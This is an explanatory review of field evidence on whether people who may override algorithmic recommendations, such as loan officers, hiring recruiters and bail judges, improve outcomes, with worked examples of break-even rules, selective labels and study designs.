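# Does Human Discretion over Algorithmic Recommendations Improve Outcomes? The Field Evidence

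## What an override is and how its value is measured

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer program scores a case or suggests what to do about it, and a person decides. Courts use it for bail, banks for loans, employers for hiring, shops for stock and prices, and hospitals for reading scans. Most research on these programs has examined whether they are accurate or biased. A smaller literature, much of it by economists, examines whether outcomes are better when the person may depart from the program's suggestion or when the organisation always follows it.

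Suppose a loan officer at a small lender receives an application, and a statistical model uses the form to estimate the chance that the applicant will default. The estimate is above the lender's cut-off, so the officer's screen shows the recommendation "refuse". The officer has discretion if the lender allows her to decide otherwise. Suppose she knows that the applicant, whose form shows two months of low income, has just signed a contract with a large customer. This is her private information because the model has no field for it. If she grants the loan, she has made an override. It would also be an override if she granted the loan because the applicant reminded her of her brother, and the lender's records would look the same in both cases.

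*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges, defines these terms formally. Some characteristics of a case are available to both the algorithm and the person, and others only to the person. The algorithm maps the shared characteristics to a score between 0 and 1, and the recommendation comes from comparing that score with a threshold. A person can therefore disagree with either the score or the threshold.

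### Augmentation and synergy

The lender could handle the same applications in three ways. The officer could decide without the model, the lender could follow every recommendation, or the officer could see each recommendation and make the final decision. The outcome of following every recommendation is the algorithm-alone benchmark.

Studies often compare the last arrangement with only one of the others, and the choice decides what they can show. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two names to keep the comparisons apart. There is augmentation when the person with the algorithm does better than the person alone. There is synergy when the person with the algorithm does better than either alone, and so better than the better of the two. Augmentation tells the lender whether the model was worth buying. It does not tell the lender whether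 the officer should keep the final say, because that depends on the algorithm-alone benchmark. (The older psychological research on clinical against statistical prediction mostly set the person alone against the formula alone, and so does not reach overrides at all.)

Both patterns occur in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The table shows the results alongside a made-up lending example, which the next paragraphs work through.

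| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with final say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |
| Lending example | 78% | 85% | 83% | Augmentation only |

When a person has the final say, their accuracy can differ from the algorithm's only because of the cases where they override it. The drop in accuracy from 73% to 69% on hotel reviews is therefore the net effect of overrides. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the algorithm overall are also worse at telling when to distrust it.

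### The break-even rule

Suppose the model gives the right answer in 850 of 1,000 applications, and the officer, working without it, gives the right answer in 780. When she sees the model's recommendations, she overrides 100 of them. She corrects a wrong recommendation in 40 of these cases and replaces a right one with a wrong answer in the other 60. The number of right answers is then 850 + 40 − 60 = 830, which is more than she would get alone but fewer than the model would.

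In a yes-or-no case, an override reverses the recommendation, so it is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Each right override therefore adds one correct decision to the number the algorithm would have made alone, and each wrong override subtracts one. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides improve outcomes only if more than half of them are right.

This test is hard to pass, even for an officer who is skilled at finding the model's mistakes. The model errs in 15% of cases, so about 15 of 100 randomly chosen overrides would be right. The officer was right in 40, but her overrides still lowered the total number of correct decisions. Augmentation requires almost no such skill here, because with only 16 right overrides out of 100 the total would have been 782, still above the 780 she gets right alone.

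Errors rarely cost the same, however. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of one kind of mistake at 1 and express the other relative to it. For the lender, let a default cost 1 and let *c* be the cost of refusing somebody who would have repaid. An override that turns a refusal into a loan saves *c* when it is right and costs 1 when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of such overrides that are right, they pay when

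$$pc > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

An override in the other direction, from loan to refusal, saves 1 when it is right and costs *c* when it is wrong, so its expected value is positive when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, both thresholds are one half. If a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, *c* is 1/4, and overrides towards lending must be right more than 80% of the time and overrides towards refusal more than 20%.

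So the value of the officer's 40 right and 60 wrong overrides depends on how many of each were refusals and how many were loans. If all 100 were refusals, they save the lender 40 and cost it 15. If all 100 were loans, they save 10 and cost 60. People can also disagree about whose losses to include in *c*. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a default hurts the lender, whereas a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

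Strictly speaking, the rule applies only to yes-or-no decisions. When the decision is about a price or a quantity of stock, both the recommendation and the override can be wrong, and the override is an improvement if it is closer to the best figure.

An officer who minds defaults more than the lender does will set a stricter threshold and refuse more people, but she may agree completely with the model's scores about who is riskier than whom. Counting her overrides as mistakes would treat her caution as a lack of skill. Angelova and colleagues, who study judges' decisions to release defendants, avoid this by comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. In lending, if the officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, the equivalent measure is the default rate among her 600 minus the default rate among the 600 whom the model scores as safest. The result is zero if she has merely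 moved the threshold, positive if her ranking of applicants is worse than the model's, and negative if it is better. It does not show whether 600 was the right number of loans to approve.

### Why overrides help or harm

An officer's ranking can differ from the model's because she weighs the shared facts differently or because she uses private information. Angelova and colleagues argue that theory does not settle whether either improves decisions. Many bail algorithms are deliberately simple, so a judge who weighs the same facts differently may predict the outcome more accurately than the score does. Private information may also help predict the outcome, or the judge may only believe that it does.

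An override can improve on an algorithm's recommendation when the person knows something the algorithm doesn't. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes overrides that rest on "rich, real-time information", such as what an adviser learns from talking to a student. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) makes the more general point that data almost never hold all the information that decision-makers have, or all their goals.

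The same two economists collect evidence for the less hopeful case. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6 percent longer after upset losses by the state university's football team, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there. A 10-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7 percent less likely to rule for the applicant. Neither finding concerns overrides, but a judge who is allowed to depart from a score might do so for similar reasons. Such influences are noise, which scatters decisions in no consistent direction, whereas bias shifts them consistently, for instance against one racial group. A person's interests can also differ from the organisation's. A loan officer whose bonus depends on how much she lends has a reason to approve loans whether or not they are likely to be repaid.

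Most people probably override sometimes on knowledge and sometimes on a hunch, and an average over all their overrides can completely hide the value of the informed ones. Suppose that the officer acted on something she knew in 30 of her 100 overrides and was right in 25 of them, and that she acted on a hunch in the other 70 and was right in 15. This gives the 40 right and 60 wrong overrides in the example. If she had made only the 30 informed overrides, the final count would have been 850 + 25 − 5 = 870, which is synergy.

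### Selective labels

All of this requires knowing which overrides were right, and usually nobody can know that for all of them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The data contain outcomes ("labels") only for cases that people decided in a particular way. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released him.

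D'Amour ran into the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When loan officers had approved an applicant the model would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. It had no such record for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved, because they never received a loan.

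In the lending example, suppose 50 of the officer's 100 overrides are loans granted against the recommendation. The lender can observe that 20 of these are right and 30 wrong, a net loss of 10 correct decisions. The other 50 are refusals of people the model would have accepted, and the lender cannot observe whether they would have repaid. If all of them would have defaulted, the officer gains 50 correct decisions; if all would have repaid, she loses 50. Her discretion is therefore worth between −60 and +40 correct decisions. The true figure is −20, but the lender cannot tell from its data even whether it is positive or negative.

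The repayment records of similar applicants who got loans can't reliably stand in for the missing outcomes of refused applicants if the officer acted on facts that aren't on the form. An applicant she refused because of such a fact differs from the ones she approved, even if their forms look alike. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that ignoring such facts leads to misleading evaluations in both bail and lending. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker has facts the algorithm lacks, the analysis yields only a partial answer. Getting a single figure requires assuming, among other things, that outcomes are missing at random once one accounts for the recorded facts. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the main argument for discretion, which is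 that officers know things that aren't on the form.

Overrides are not a random sample of cases either. The officer overrides the model when she disagrees with it, so her 100 overrides are poor evidence of how she would do if the lender urged her to make 300. Comparing her with colleagues can also mislead, because an officer who overrides often may work in a district whose applicants the model fits badly.

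The recorded outcome may also be an incomplete measure of what the decision-maker wants. A lender that means to widen access to credit, for example, cares about more than repayment. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for factors that matter to people but that a model aimed at the available labels reflects incompletely. An override that looks like an error on the recorded outcome may serve one of those other aims. Bail appeals to researchers partly because its aims can be narrower. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law permits judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, whereas judges passing sentence or colleges choosing students may legitimately pursue several aims at once.

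### What each study design can show

The most informative design would randomly decide, for each loan application, whether the officer may override the recommendation or must let it stand. Selective labels do much less harm in this design, for a reason Ben-Michael and colleagues explain. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of applicants who would repay. If the group with officer discretion has 20 fewer loans to good borrowers per thousand applicants than the other group, it must also have 20 more refusals of good borrowers, even though nobody can identify which refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups. Applicants must not learn which group they are in, since that might change their behaviour.

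Ben-Michael and colleagues derived the result for a different kind of trial, which randomises whether a judge sees the recommendation. This design measures augmentation exactly, but it gives only upper and lower limits for the comparison with the algorithm alone, because the algorithm decides no cases alone in the trial. The limits are wider when people disagree with the algorithm more often. Even so, this design is more feasible in courts and hospitals, where law or caution often requires a person to make the final decision.

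When nobody will randomize cases, the duty roster can sometimes serve the same purpose. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) showed that which judge hears a bail case in New York City depends largely on who is working that day. Strict and lenient judges therefore face similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have jailed, so researchers can observe some of the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues extend the pattern across judges to estimate how often all defendants below a given risk score would misbehave if released. When they ignored the roster and assumed only the best and worst cases for detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Using the roster requires some extrapolation beyond the outcomes observed even for lenient judges,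 and researchers have to know what the judges are aiming for.

Comparing managers who override often with those who rarely do gives weaker evidence. It can show that frequent overriders get worse results, but the researcher has to rule out that they had harder cases. It also compares more discretion with less, so the researcher has to infer what would happen with none.

The simulated counterfactual is the weakest method when used alone. Researchers apply the algorithm to old cases, fill in missing outcomes from similar cases, and count the results. Kleinberg and colleagues began this way, called the necessary assumption a strong one, and used the roster to check it. A simulation is easy to run and can cover hundreds of thousands of cases, but it estimates what would happen if everyone followed the algorithm. If the people who made the old decisions never saw a recommendation, it compares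 the algorithm with human judgment alone and doesn't measure the effect of overrides.

### Three positions

Some people want to limit discretion because they believe most people's overrides make outcomes worse on balance, and they say organisations should make overriding rare or difficult. Supporters of discretion believe that people close to a case often know things that aren't in any dataset, and that this knowledge improves decisions. Others think people and machines shouldn't share a decision, and would assign each case entirely to whichever is likely to do better on it.

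Part of the disagreement is about whether pooled experimental results apply to workplaces, and whether rules, incentives or training can raise the share of overrides that are correct. The rest is about what to count, since an average of defaults or arrests leaves out an organisation's other aims, what happens when the model fails, and the skill that staff may lose by following it.

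## The case for limiting discretion: managers who hire against test scores

People who want to limit discretion accept that managers sometimes have good reason to hire against the test scores. They argue that a company can't reliably tell these exceptions from the bad ones, because it can check an applicant's scores but not what a manager concluded from an interview. If exceptions make hires worse on average, the company should allow fewer, even if that rules out some good exceptions.

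The main workplace evidence for this view comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that recruit for the same low-skilled service job. A confidentiality agreement prevents the paper from naming the job, but the work is similar to data entry, call-centre work or grading standardised tests. Each worker does essentially one task, alone. The study's main measure of a good hire is tenure, or how long the worker stayed. Tenure mattered a great deal to the firms because they all paid for training, which often took weeks, and the median worker left after 99 days.

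An outside company supplied the test, an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, reasoning and job situations. The company's algorithm compared the answers with the records of earlier workers, especially how soon they left, and gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score. The managers in the study were human resources recruiters. Their firms encouraged them to use the scores but let them hire whom they preferred.

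| Score | Share of applicants | Share of these hired | Average stay of those who had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 48% | 23% | 122 days |
| Yellow | 32% | 18% | 110 days |
| Red | 20% | 8% | 92 days |

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired at the same location with and without it. Across nearly 266,000 hires, testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25%. This is the effect of augmentation, where managers see the test results but still make the decisions, so it doesn't show whether tenure would have risen further if managers had simply followed the test's colour ratings.

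### Why the number of exceptions is informative

To get at that question, the study uses a model of a manager who may know more than the test but may also want something other than what the firm wants. Green applicants are better than yellow ones on average, though individuals vary widely around both averages. The manager sees the colour and forms a private impression of each applicant's quality, *a*, which may be precise or very noisy. She then ranks applicants by

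$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b.$$

Here *b* is anything else that sways her but is unrelated to quality. It might be a shared hobby, a preference for people of a certain background, or an overconfident misreading of the interview. The weight *k* runs from 0, for a manager who cares only about quality, to 1, for one who ignores it. Prejudice and honest error both count as bias in this model because they do the firm the same harm.

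A manager with no bias and no private information would hire only greens, as long as there were enough of them. A manager makes more exceptions as her impressions become more precise, because she can spot yellows who are better than some of the greens. She also makes more exceptions as *k* rises, because she finds more yellows she likes. But better information improves her hires, while stronger bias makes them worse.

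So we can judge whether exceptions are wise by how they relate to results, but not by their number alone. If the managers who make the most exceptions also get the best hires, managers differ mainly in what they know. If those managers get the worst hires, the differences must also come from bias or error.

### Measuring exceptions

A manager who needs 20 people and has only 10 green applicants has to hire some yellows, and a simple count would treat her as defiant. Hoffman and colleagues therefore measure exceptions against the applicants available. They define a pool as the people whom one manager is considering at one location in one month. Within it they count every pair in which the lower-scoring applicant got the job and the higher-scoring one did not, and divide by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced:

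$$\text{Exception rate} = \frac{N^{h}_{y}\,N^{nh}_{g} + N^{h}_{r}\left(N^{nh}_{g} + N^{nh}_{y}\right)}{\text{maximum number of exceptions}}$$

The letters *g*, *y* and *r* stand for the colours, *h* for hired and *nh* for not hired.

Suppose a manager hires 2 greens and 1 yellow from a pool of 5 green, 3 yellow and 2 red applicants. The yellow was hired ahead of 3 greens, which makes 3 violations of the test's ranking. She would have made the most violations by hiring both reds and one yellow. Each red would then have been hired ahead of 5 greens and 2 yellows, and the yellow ahead of 5 greens, for a total of 7 + 7 + 5 = 19. Her exception rate is her violations divided by this maximum, 3/19, or 0.16. If she had hired three applicants at random, she would have averaged about 7 violations, a rate of 0.38.

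The formula gives an exception more weight when the manager passes over more people. Hiring one yellow ahead of 100 greens counts for much more than hiring one ahead of a single green. The results hold under other definitions, including one that gives 2 points for each green hire and 1 for each yellow.

### What happened when managers made exceptions

After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from some 403,000 applicants. The average exception rate was 22%, with a standard deviation across managers of about 10 percentage points. Managers took the test into account, since 86% of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced. But some managers consistently made more exceptions than others.

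Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 7% shorter tenure for the workers they hired, or 6% after adjusting for the local labour market, trends at the location and the make-up of the applicant pool. On the paper's estimates, a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers at the 90th. These estimates are not very precise. With all the adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for the 6% figure runs from almost zero to about 11%.

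A second comparison uses whole locations, including their records from before the test. At a location with an average exception rate, testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points. That gain was 0.14 log points smaller for each additional standard deviation in the exception rate. Testing therefore lengthened tenure by about 0.09 log points at a location one standard deviation above the average and about 0.37 at a location one standard deviation below it.

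Both results concern managers or locations with many exceptions, and they don't show whether the individual exceptions were mistakes. Normally we can't observe how long a rejected green would have stayed, which is the selective labels problem again. But some applicants whom a manager passed over one month were hired at the same location in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared them with the lower-scoring people hired ahead of them from the same pool. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer than reds, and both differences were statistically significant.

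So the evidence against hiring reds is much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the study's first version, gives 8% for greens over yellows and 24% for greens over reds, but the revised study roughly halved both estimates.

### Why a negative slope does not condemn every exception

Suppose every manager makes 10 well-informed exceptions per 100 hires, each of which adds 30 days of tenure, and some managers make another 20 out of bias, each of which loses 12 days. Compared with following the test strictly, the managers with 10 exceptions gain 300 days, and those with 30 gain 300 − 240 = 60 days. Managers who make more exceptions get worse results, as in the study, but both groups do better than they would by following the test.

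The numbers are invented, but the same possibility remains in the real comparison across managers, because none of the firms banned exceptions altogether. The average manager's exception rate is about two standard deviations above zero, so a prediction for a firm with no exceptions is at or beyond the edge of the data.

In the invented example, the people hired as exceptions would have stayed longer than the applicants passed over for them. In the real data they did not, so it is hard to believe that most exceptions were good ones, especially where managers hired reds. The comparison doesn't rule out that a minority of managers or exceptions improved on the test.

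The authors seem to have become more cautious about this themselves. Club Troppo's *Another one for the robots* (2015), a blog post, quotes the original abstract, according to which firms "can improve worker quality by limiting managerial discretion". The published abstract drops that sentence and concludes that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they know more. In the text, the advice is that firms "may wish" to reduce exceptions, particularly among the managers who make the most. (A theoretical follow-up by the economist Alexander Frankel finds conditions in which a cap on exceptions is the best policy.)

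### Objections to the study

The data record hires but not job offers, which is their most serious gap. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the study counts an exception she didn't choose to make. Such false exceptions could produce the main result even if managers were unbiased, because where greens have better alternatives, managers would hire more yellows and workers would also leave sooner.

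Hoffman and colleagues reply that the average manager hired from 18 pools, so an unlucky month or two makes little difference, and that they adjust for local unemployment. They also find the same pattern when they use only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where a manager is less likely to have run out of greens. These pools account for 84% of hires. Still, a manager who is bad at persuading applicants to accept offers would look like one who likes to overrule the test, and his hires might leave early because he had described the job badly. Hoffman and colleagues accept that the problem would remain if some managers regularly had more refusals than others at the same location with similar applicants.

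Nobody randomly assigned discretion either. Managers who made many exceptions may have had green applicants who were weak in ways the colour didn't capture, or the test may have worked badly where they were. Greens stayed longer than yellows, and yellows longer than reds, whatever the manager's exception rate, which is evidence against the second explanation. The comparison with passed-over applicants is partly a test of the first, because if a manager had rightly seen that the greens were weak, the yellows hired instead would have outlasted them.

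That comparison also has a selection problem. It includes only the passed-over greens whom the firm later hired, and they may be better than the greens it never hired, which would make the test look better than it is. The paper considers a different concern, that these greens were unavailable at first because they were considering other jobs, and finds no relation between such delays and how good a worker turned out to be.

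Tenure could also be the wrong measure. The test company built its algorithm largely to predict turnover, so judging managers by turnover favours the test, and a manager might knowingly hire people who work fast and leave early. For about a quarter of hires, at 6 of the 15 firms, the study also has output per hour, measured as calls handled or entries typed. Managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers. The estimated effect is slightly negative and not significant, and the data rule out an improvement of 2% or more of a standard deviation in output for each standard deviation of exceptions. This is fairly strong evidence about the speed of work, but it doesn't cover quality or the nine firms without output data.

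Managers may have had another aim that output data would not measure. A manager at the test company told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling vacancies, such as 20 new people by the first of March. Some also have targets for short-term tenure, such as the share of hires who last 90 days. A recruiter in a hurry could have good reason to hire a yellow applicant who can start on Monday. This could reflect incentives misaligned with the firm's interests, or it could be what the firm asked for.

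*Discretion in Hiring* mostly concedes that its result may not apply elsewhere. A manager's impressions may be worth more when the job is complex or involves a team, and the paper cites studies of skilled work in which human judgement added information. Its recruiters also don't supervise the people they hire. Unlike a shop manager who hires her own staff, they see little of how their exceptions turn out and have no reason to choose people they would personally work well with.

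### Software engineers and a randomised interview

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a more skilled job and, unlike Hoffman and colleagues, had random assignment. A large company recruiting software engineers trained an algorithm on several years of its own applications to predict who would receive an offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applicants. Around 800 had an estimated chance of an offer of at least 10%. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these and left the other half to its professional résumé screeners, who didn't know about the experiment. The interviewers didn't know whether a candidate had been selected automatically or by a screener.

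The automatic interviews partly solve the selective labels problem, because they show how applicants the screeners would have rejected perform. These applicants made up about 30% of the algorithm's choices, and 37% of them passed the interview. They were 14% more likely to get an offer than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen. They were also more likely to accept, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

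The screeners in this comparison never saw a recommendation, so their refusals were not overrides. Cowgill's evidence on overrides comes from the other half of the experiment, where the company told screeners that the algorithm had chosen an applicant and asked whether they agreed, although the interview would go ahead regardless. They agreed in 85% of cases, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice agreed with it in only 60%. Telling screeners the algorithm's choice therefore removed most of the disagreement.

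The screeners also rated these applicants from 1 to 5. On their own, the ratings helped to predict who would pass the interview, but they added nothing once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. He found no group of applicants for whom the screeners' judgement was more accurate than the algorithm. He concludes that limiting or eliminating discretion reduced both interviews for people who fail and rejections of people who would have passed.

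This goes further than Hoffman and colleagues do, and the evidence is less complete. The draft has blanks where some of its key comparisons should be. The algorithm could add people to the interview list but not remove them, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the company rejected everybody with a low score. The screeners worked from the same résumés as the algorithm, so they had little private information to contribute. The interviewers, who did meet the applicants, kept their discretion.

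Cowgill argues that the algorithm could improve on the company's past decisions, even though it was trained on them, because the screeners were inconsistent. Suppose they repeatedly choose between a graduate of an elite college, who would pass the interview 30% of the time, and a graduate of another college, who would pass 60% of the time. They prefer the elite graduate but pick the other one in 40% of cases, depending on mood or who is on duty. The algorithm is trained only on who received an offer. That is 0.6 × 30% = 18% of the elite graduates and 0.4 × 60% = 24% of the others, so it learns to prefer the others. If the screeners had picked the other graduate in only 20% of cases, the figures would be 24% and 12%, and the algorithm would have learned their bias and applied it every time.

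One drawback of limiting discretion is that a firm that always follows the score hires no low-scoring applicants, so it stops learning how they perform. Cowgill notes that random experiments would provide this evidence more efficiently than human inconsistency does, but a firm would have to decide to run them.

*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, reports a field experiment with recorded interviews in which an AI assessment also predicted applicants' later success in finding employment substantially better than human recruiters did. Like Cowgill's main comparison, the experiment tests the algorithm's judgement against the recruiters' own and does not measure overrides.

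### Recruiters who know how accurate the algorithm is

Letting a recruiter make the final decision adds little if she stops paying attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, based on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected. Some recruiters worked without help. Others got recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told how accurate the recommendations were.

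Dell'Acqua found that recommendations at every level of accuracy improved the recruiters' decisions on average. This result is often misreported. For example, *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI decide worse than recruiters with none. Surprisingly, recruiters with the 75% accurate algorithm did better than those with the 85% accurate one. The difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but weaker when he counted only whether decisions were right or wrong.

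Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent longer on each application and followed the advice less often. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when the recommendation leaves them in enough doubt. A better algorithm leaves them in doubt less often, so they miss a larger share of its mistakes. A firm that keeps its recruiters as a safeguard against a good algorithm's mistakes may therefore be paying for checks they don't make.

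His analysis compares groups of recruiters with one another, so it measures augmentation, not whether their overrides beat the algorithm alone. The exception is the group that received only correct recommendations, where every override was a mistake. Those recruiters knew the algorithm was perfect and still did not always follow it. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% algorithm, but worse with the 85% and perfect algorithms.

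## The case for limiting discretion: bail judges who depart from risk scores

Hoffman and colleagues could rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Bail researchers have a better chance of learning how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, because lenient judges often release people much like those whom strict judges jail.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on his promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, set money bail, or detain him. Her decision is mainly a prediction of whether he will miss his court date or commit a crime while free. It isn't meant to punish him, because no court has found him guilty yet.

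A risk score turns facts from the defendant's file into points. One of the best-known tools, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about age, charges and criminal record, and leaves out race and gender. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such tools and note that most are simple statistical formulas, not machine learning. They cite a review of six bail tools, which found that when one defendant who misbehaved was compared with one who didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This level of accuracy leaves plenty of room for a judge with other useful information to improve on the scores.

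### New York judges and a simulated algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more sophisticated model on arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. They then asked what would have happened if the model had made the decisions.

Differences in leniency make it possible to compare the algorithm's choices with those of strict judges. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The duty roster gives both groups similar defendants. If the algorithm jails the 10 it considers riskiest among the 90 whom the lenient judges released, 80 remain, as many as the strict judges released. If fewer of these 80 failed to appear than of the strict judges' 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. The outcomes of all 90 are known, so the comparison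 doesn't require guessing how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

In one simulation, using the algorithm reduced misconduct by up to about 25% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to about 42% with no increase in misconduct.

The judges never saw the model's predictions, so none of their decisions was an override, although people often quote these figures as a reason to bind judges to algorithms. If the judges had seen a recommendation, they might have followed it in the cases they found hard and rejected it only when they knew something important.

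### Comparing judges with the score at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have a score, in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted risk scoring earlier than most of the United States. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detaining defendants with the top score for a new arrest, in about 16% of cases, and releasing the rest.

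Judges were free to override the algorithm and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

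Judge A releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of those released, or 17%, misbehave. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. We need to know how many of those 800 would misbehave if all were released, but judges have detained some of them.

The other judges' decisions help to fill this gap. Judges get cases by shift, so each sees a similar mix of low-scoring defendants. Judge B releases 80% of the defendants whose scores would put them in the algorithm's 800, and 11% of those she releases misbehave. Judge C releases 90%, and 12% of those released misbehave. A straight line through these two points reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%. So the algorithm's 800 releases would produce 104 cases of misconduct, 32 fewer than Judge A's, which means her overrides have raised the misconduct rate by 4 percentage points.

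The real analysis fits the line to all 62 judges and repeats the exercise for a range of score cut-offs, so that both strict and lenient judges have a suitable comparison. It then estimates the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. This estimate adjusts for luck, which will make some judges look good or bad, particularly those with few cases.

### What the overrides did

Judges' overrides raised misconduct among the people they released by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of people, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people.

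The 2.4-point and 70% figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and still say that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly robust. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, rather than to 100%, and made both best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple score with a machine-learning model like the one in the New York study. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, which suggests that the result wasn't just bad luck.

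The comparison with a lottery is much less reliable. It has a large standard error, 14 percentage points, and the estimate falls from 69% to 41% without the adjustment for which shift a case fell in. It also implies, oddly, that the defendants judges detained would have misbehaved less often than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, which is about 13.2 cases of misconduct for every 100 people arrested. The working paper estimates that releasing everybody would have led to 14.7 cases. The 17 people in every 100 whom judges detained would then have added only 1.5 cases, a misconduct rate of about 9%.

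This would mean that the people judges jailed were a good deal safer than the people they released. That is possible but surprising, because 42% of those jailed had a recommendation to detain, compared with 10% of those released. The 14.7 figure is uncertain enough that the rate among detained defendants could also be around 20%, in which case the judges did better than a lottery on average.

The paper also claims that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The rate among released defendants would have fallen from 15.9% to 14.7%, but total incidents would have risen from 13.2 to 14.7 for every 100 people arrested. The better argument for the algorithm is that it could have released as many people as the judges did with about 300 fewer offences a year.

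### What the better judges did differently

If 10% of judges improve on the algorithm, a court might want to let them override it and restrict the others. But the estimates are too noisy to identify those judges individually. Angelova and colleagues instead separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. The remaining judges handled about a fifth of the cases, so they are a broader group than the 10%, but their misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's on average. The rate for the judges likely to be worse was 3.5 points above the algorithm's.

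The better judges did not override the risk scores less often than the others, whereas in the hiring study the managers who made the most exceptions got the worst results. The bail finding weakens the case for capping the number of overrides, the simplest way to limit discretion, because a cap would restrict good and bad judges about equally.

The two groups also overrode the score in cases that looked similar. At each risk score they released similar shares of defendants, and they gave similar weight to the facts in the score. Angelova and colleagues then built a model of each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the city's score. But defendants released by the better judges committed less misconduct than those judges' model would have produced, and defendants released by the weaker judges committed more.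 So the difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the score leaves out.

Judges had little of this private information to use. Those in the city usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charge. The weaker judges were much less willing to release people with an out-of-state address, even though having one hardly predicted misconduct. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat or as having some other aggravating factor, even though these flags predicted misconduct.

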